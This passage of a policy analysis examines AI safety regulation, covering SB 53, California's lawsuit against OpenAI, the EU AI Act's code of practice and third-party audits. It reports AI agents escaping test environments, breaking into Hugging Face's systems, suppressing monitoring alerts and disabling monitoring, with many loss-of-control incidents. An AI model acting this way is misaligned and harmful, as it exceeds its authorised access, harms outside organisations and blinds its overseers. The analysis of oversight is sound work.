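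These divisions matter because a standard can strengthen the people in an organisation who already share the standard's aim, as it did for some nurses in English intensive care units. Anthropic's policy gives such people some help by letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously and by promising not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports and can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the complete reports. Anthropic says it narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

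### Whether outside rules can build a safety culture

Some people who work on AI safety argue that regulation cannot produce the kind of organisation needed to handle dangerous AI safely. Warning signs may be subtle, and stopping a large project is awkward and expensive. Researchers who disagree with a decision to stop can take their knowledge to a competitor. Safety would therefore depend on engineers and managers throughout the company who look for trouble and are ready to stop work when they find it. A law can forbid particular actions, but people who think a rule is pointless will do the minimum it requires, and may come to resent safety work in general.

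The nuclear plants that put their compulsory safety engineers in the car park fit this argument well, but Karnofsky saw a risk of the same behaviour under a policy that Anthropic had written for itself. He warns that people who have to carry out a measure that seems unreasonable to them may concentrate on satisfying its wording. This suggests that the problem depends less on who wrote the rule than on whether it makes sense to the people who have to follow it.

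Other cases count against the argument. In American school districts, English intensive care units and the nuclear industry, outside pressure came first and at least some commitment followed. Commitment took years to form in the schools, though, and AI developers release new models every few months, so it may not have time to form there.

The argument is therefore too strong if it means that outside rules never contribute to a safety culture. A regulator cannot make engineers care, but it can require a company to test its models, record what it finds and give somebody the authority to stop a project. These requirements would help employees who already care, and might persuade some of the others. The argument is more convincing as a warning about a company in which nobody with influence wants the rules to work.

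### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who works alongside staff could notice things that never appear in a risk report, such as a test that engineers routinely skip or a warning that managers ignore.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

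The experiment in Gujarat raises the questions of who chooses any such auditor, who pays it and who rechecks its work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports address these only in part. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for their income, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic still selects them, and nobody repeats their work.

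Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could not get the Peach Bottom plant shut down until the government regulator ordered it. The White House accord gives nobody the power to issue such an order.

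## California's frontier AI law and its case against OpenAI

The White House accord is voluntary, but California can fine AI companies for breaking their own safety rules. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The act made publishing a safety framework a legal duty but left most of the framework's content to the company.

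### What a developer must do

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall only on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trained such a model would have to report serious incidents but would not need a framework.

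A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

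| Duty | Who must meet it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
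| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The summaries and incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps individual reports confidential and must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

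The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that it is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. This could strengthen the position of employees who already share the law's aim, but the protection does not cover an engineer in another department who comes across a danger.

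These employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them, but only the state attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year, so such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

### A duty the developer can rewrite

SB 53 is management-based regulation, because it requires a company to plan for its own hazards and follow the plan. This suits frontier AI in some ways. Models change every few months, so a test written into law could soon be useless. Catastrophes are also too rare for a regulator to judge companies by how many they cause.

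The weakness is that the developer decides how much its plan requires. Suppose a company promises to test its models' hacking ability every month, then finds this too expensive and changes the promise to once a year. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and explain it within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. From then on, the state can enforce only the yearly test.

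The framework must still cover all ten topics, but for several of them the developer only has to describe its approach. For example, a company could apparently satisfy the requirement on using outside experts to assess risks by explaining that it seldom uses them. Promising more also gives the attorney general more grounds to sue, so a company's lawyers have reason to recommend a vague framework.

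Requiring companies to explain changes gives critics reasons they can challenge. In February 2026, Anthropic published a long justification for dropping its pledge to pause, and outsiders examined it closely. But their criticism did not persuade the company to restore the pledge, and SB 53 does not require a justification to be convincing.

Companies can also keep separate documents for the state and for themselves. OpenAI had long used its Preparedness Framework to assess its models, but in May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could keep its more demanding commitments in the document it does not regard as legally binding. But a court might not accept that division, because SB 53 defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols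 for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) describes the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine which protections the model needed.

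OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents it published with these models did not mention the tiers and had no sections for the four risks. They did report results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July.

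OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

This reply treats the Frontier Governance Framework more as a description than as a set of promises. For hacking and weapons, OpenAI might reasonably argue that it did the promised work under other headings. That argument is harder to make for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework has no corresponding assessment.

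If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. It may have followed the framework if it assigned them internally without publishing them, but still breached the separate duty to publish summaries of its assessments. The Midas Project can see that the tiers are missing from the published documents, but it cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned them. It also could not easily detect a company publishing a tier that its staff had barely tested.

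Three violations would cost at most $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million for twelve violations. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so a court might not enforce that part of OpenAI's promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI could therefore have avoided this accusation by not promising the tiers.

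An earlier accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI rejected it in February, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new...* (2026). Neither accusation is an official finding. When the attorney general's office announced its investigation of OpenAI in September, it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

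### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, about a month after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no other major AI company had yet called for changes to the law.

The attack had not triggered any of SB 53's disclosure rules. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack counts if it causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The only other qualifying incidents are theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack was a break-in at one company with no reported injuries,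 so it does not fit easily into any of these categories.

The deception category could matter in other cases. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe. The company would initially decide that for itself.

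OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, when developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

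This was a smaller change from 2025 than the headline suggests. In August of that year, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking California not to add its own layer of rules. It proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI objected to California's approach but did not reject all regulation, and its proposal would have let it satisfy several governments with one set of procedures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September.

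OpenAI may have asked for the amendment because what happened in July changed its view of the danger. The company called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and said it would strengthen its controls and isolate its tests better. The amendment addressed testing, where the failure occurred.

However, OpenAI's definition of an incident closely fitted the already well-known case. It would not cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, because it applies only to the systems of another organisation, though the separate request on internal controls might help with that. It would probably not cover a model that filed a false police report, because that exposes no confidential information. A company mainly worried about losing control of its models would have reason to want a broader definition.

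Convergent goals explain this narrowness better. OpenAI had already promised to pay for better monitoring, and a law would make its competitors do the same. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, so a new rule would not have singled OpenAI out. In September, Sam Altman also called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. The nuclear utilities reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island, when each had an interest in making the others spend on safety.

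Reputation is the hardest motive to rule out. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the request, since only the legislature could act on it, and the request made the company look responsible after weeks of bad publicity. It came before the attorney general announced a formal investigation in September, but OpenAI could have expected one.

The evidence best fits convergent goals, probably combined with some concern for reputation and some real alarm inside the company. If so, OpenAI's support should hold for rules that burden every developer similarly and weaken for rules that would expose more of its failures. OpenAI soon had an opportunity to disclose more in California's investigation, although a company facing a possible lawsuit has reasons for caution unrelated to its views on regulation.

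### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of September. On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

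The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

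The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that investigators have not confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The number is alarming, but we cannot judge how dangerous the incidents were without details of each one.

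The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a plaintiff can base a claim of "unlawful" business practice on a breach of another law. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's main duty, but in the complaint's introduction the state uses this accusation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

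The older laws suit the state's purposes in some respects. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to find that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework or missed a report, and could ask the court for a penalty. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can also ask for an injunction, a court order to change what the company does. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. A judge would then prescribe measures, which SB 53 avoids.

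The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fine would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. On the smaller count, the injunction would matter much more to OpenAI than the fine.

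### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions.

The other laboratories' disclosures support part of this. They show that OpenAI's models are not unusual in escaping from tests, but not that its precautions were adequate or its public statements accurate.

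OpenAI and the state also disagree about how much the company cooperated. Pusateri says OpenAI has dealt constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This disagreement should be easier to resolve than the one over safety culture, since a court can compare what the state asked for with what it received.

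If the allegation is true, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in September, reported in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". But a company can publish a great deal voluntarily and still resist a subpoena, because it chooses what to leave out of its voluntary disclosures.

By mid-November no court had ruled on any of these claims. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

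California has a lot to lose by driving AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and says this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued OpenAI after a notorious incident, but a less visible breach of a framework might not receive the same attention.

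### When honesty becomes evidence

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a separate case on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Advocacy groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, and these four also relied on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and ask a court to intervene.

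Much of their argument relies on the companies' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The attorney general similarly relies on OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and on the 80 incidents the company disclosed.

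Using these statements is legitimate because a company that knows about a danger is more responsible for it than one that could not have known. But executives may decide in response to write fewer warnings and count fewer incidents. The nuclear industry's own inspectors may have avoided this problem by keeping their grades secret.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It exempts incident reports from public records law and makes it illegal to withhold the most serious incidents. But a company that carefully investigates the many smaller failures below the law's thresholds still risks giving its opponents better evidence than a company that does not look. A legal duty to monitor models during testing, like the one OpenAI requested, would reduce the advantage of not looking, provided somebody checked that companies complied.

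### Outside checks in other state laws

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that it followed its framework. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could look for failures that the Midas Project could not see, such as a test that staff recorded but did not run properly.

An audit's usefulness depends on who hires the auditor. Gujarat's auditors reported far more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Illinois could ask developers to pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. But random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms have the skills to examine a frontier model and some of those already work for the developers.

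In the spring of 2025, California legislators also debated a version of SB 813 that would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. Developers could have chosen among the approved bodies, so a strict body might have lost business to a lenient one. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that was too lenient, but only after finding out that it was.

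AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed requiring auditors to enrol on a public register and follow rules of conduct. This could exclude some unqualified or dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were also licensed. The bill did not itself require developers to undergo audits or stop them from choosing their own auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives government a larger role than California's law does. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. As in California, these developers must publish safety frameworks, but they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

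A public office does not depend on a developer for its next contract, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. It may still depend on the developer for information. If its staff mostly read the frameworks and reports that companies send them, they will readily notice a missing document but struggle to tell when engineers have stopped following a framework. To do better, the office would need staff who can repeat some of a developer's tests, and it would have to compete with the companies it oversees to hire them.

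## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has a public office like the one New York is creating. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The Act imposes broad duties on these companies and leaves most of the detail to a separate code of practice, which they can choose to sign.

### Binding duties and an optional code

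The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every developer must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. Each developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a developer from these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing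 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that concern the Commission: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. A group of independent experts wrote the code to help answer such questions, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

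A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it has met its legal duties. One that refuses has the same duties but must convince the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In practice, the code may influence what the AI Office expects of companies that refuse to sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters "another way".

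### The safety chapter, step by step

A signatory first writes a safety framework, gives it to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year. It then takes each new model through a series of steps. Suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be good at hacking.

When the company identifies the model's risks, it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as dangers to public health or fundamental rights. It therefore has to include hacking in its assessment even if its own staff see no problem there.

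The company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers based on measurable abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For hacking, a model in the bottom tier might be able to exploit well-known flaws, and one in the top tier might be able to break into a well-defended network unaided. The company chooses the boundaries between tiers and which tiers are acceptable, but it has to justify its choices and leave a margin for error.

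The company runs light checks during training, at points it has set beforehand. Before release, it must test the model more thoroughly and estimate how likely and how serious the harm could be. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it or withhold the model. It might filter the training data, block dangerous requests or give access only to trusted users. The company also needs a security plan that lists the attackers the plan is meant to stop. These must include insiders, some of whom Anthropic excluded from its own standard in May 2025.

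Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. The public may see only a summary. After release, the company must watch for serious incidents and report them to the AI Office by deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
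| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the second row more easily than it fits any category in SB 53.

The chapter also covers company culture, which regulators usually leave alone. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which leaders set an example and staff can challenge decisions about risk without being punished. One suggested sign of success is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. A company could produce good survey results without changing much, but its safety staff can still quote the promise to a reluctant manager, which is how some English nurses used Matching Michigan.

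### What developers won and lost in the drafting

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May 2025 and came out two months late.

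Developers had better access than most participants because the chairs held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained that this gave the largest companies a privileged role. The chairs had a reason to consult the companies closely, since few outsiders know how to test a frontier model, but the companies would also have to pay for any test that went into the code.

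Developers got some of what they wanted. An early list of risks that they had to address included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made it optional, and several members of the European Parliament objected. Companies could also still define their own risk tiers. But the code kept external testing and still covered the risk of harmful manipulation. When Google signed, it warned that the Act and the code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

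The drafts do not show why the chairs made each change. The chairs may have dropped discrimination from the compulsory list because companies complained, or because it is hard to measure in the way one measures a model's help with a biological weapon. The final code is stricter than some developers wanted, so developers did not control the process, but the code relies heavily on their judgement.

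### Who signed and who refused

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Amazon and IBM also signed. No major Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published in August 2025.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

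Meta's complaint about scope had some basis. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", while the code normally requires external testers. But the EU commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, that obligation applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code; otherwise, the companies that signed have promised more than the law requires.

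Meta may have had another reason that Kaplan did not give. For years it released models whose weights anybody could download. If a developer later discovers a danger in such a model, it cannot recall the model or add a filter to every copy. Some of the code's measures would therefore have been harder for Meta to carry out than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of safety practices at Meta and the signatories before and after the code. Such a comparison could help show the code's effect, since all of them are subject to the same law. The scattered evidence does not clearly favour the signatories. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October 2026 Virkkunen listed incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had lost control of AI agents. All but Meta had signed the code. Despite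 refusing to sign, Meta has also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its safety, because a company that does not look for incidents may have none to disclose. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic found its three break-ins only after reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, probably in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

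A fair comparison would also have to account for selection effects, because companies that already had safety frameworks could sign with less extra work. It would measure only what the code adds to the law. If Meta ran the same tests to satisfy the Act, the comparison would show no difference between Meta and the signatories, even though the Act might have changed all of them. The AI Office is best placed to make the comparison because it can ask the same questions of companies that signed and companies that refused.

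xAI's partial signature shows a different limit. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used its Grok chatbot on the social network X to undress photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X had filed three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, and none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk.

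The AI code requires its signatories to address four listed risks, which makes those risks harder to leave out. Sexual images of children are not on the list, so xAI could keep every specific promise about the four risks and still have a product that did serious harm of another kind.

### The Commission's powers

For the first year after the Act's duties took effect, the AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler describes its approach in that period as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) and Help Net Security. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

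The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far above California's maximum.

Procedural rules followed on 10 August. They cover how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it conducts a case that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A later draft would let each of six investigative steps restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company could then gain little by delaying its answers until the limit expired.

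### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates its first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about twenty others about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, external testing, and companies' monitoring of their models after release.

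A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's formal tools. It does not imply that a company has broken the law, but a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model.

The Commission did not at first say which companies had received requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The same day, a panel of scientists that advises the AI Office held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the office had found them insufficient. California's attorney general made a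 similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas.

The Commission went further on 6 November and sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a formal finding or a fine, though some news reports describe this as an investigation.

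Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply inside a test environment. The official argues that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, but no court has ruled on that reading.

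Signing the code could matter a great deal if, as some lawyers argue, the Act does not cover all of a model's development. The code's safety chapter applies throughout development, so OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks that the Act might not cover. Meta made no such promise. But the code is voluntary, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking a promise about conduct that the law exempts.

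### Evidence of adoption, practice and results

The clearest evidence so far is about adoption, and it is mixed. Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the code. But according to Mondaq, the companies that received the copyright questions had not published a proper summary of their training data a year after that requirement took effect, and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some may still be within the law, because older models have a later deadline.

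The code may have influenced documents outside the EU, including OpenAI's framework for California. The four risks in that framework closely match the code's compulsory list, and they include manipulation, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But if OpenAI never assigned the risk tiers it had promised, the code changed only its paperwork.

Incident reporting is better evidence of changed practice. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. ECO also quotes her as saying that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

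The larger changes of 2026 are difficult to attribute to the Act. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs in July, before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed public incidents, and European pressure was at most one influence among several. The companies' answers to the November questions should give more direct evidence about practice, but they will be self-reported.

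There is no evidence yet that the code has reduced harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year after OpenAI signed the code, so it does not prevent every serious incident. The attack does not show that the code is useless, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it, and the AI Office had no power to enforce the Act at the time.

### Why begin with broad principles

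*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that it would be a mistake for a regulator to start with detailed rules of its own, even though these could reduce its reliance on developers. The paper distinguishes high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be "safe and secure", from specific rules, such as a requirement to test models by a set procedure.

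Specific rules set out exactly what a company must do and make violations easier to prove. But such rules become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A general principle can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it leaves the company less certain of what is required and gives the regulator more work. Governments can combine the two, for example by setting a fixed deadline for reporting an incident and a general standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

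Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles because safety practices are still new, the risks are changing quickly, and developers know more than regulators about both. They also think a regulator is better able to judge whether a company's own test is adequate than to write a detailed test itself. As regulators learn more, they should probably replace some principles with rules.

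Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they also want regulators and independent third parties to oversee companies closely, and they call on governments to build up their own expertise urgently. Without that oversight, a company under commercial pressure would be free to decide what counts as acceptable under a principle such as "keep risk acceptable".

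The Act and the code broadly follow this plan, but few staff oversee compliance. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, the American nuclear industry sent about 20 of its own inspectors to examine a single site.

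The office can bring in outside experts, so its staff numbers understate what it can do. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament still considers its capacity too small. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power itself, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

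### Whether companies are setting their own standard

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* takes a more pessimistic view of the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or the payment of benefits. It argues that companies' own choices will become the standard before regulators know enough to replace them. Companies were supposed to certify these systems against technical standards written by independent European bodies. The bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

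Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and no standard limits how many innocent people it may flag. The agency or its supplier writes down an error rate it considers reasonable. When somebody later sues, that document may be the court's only description of good practice. The next company copies it, and one organisation's choice gradually becomes the legal standard.

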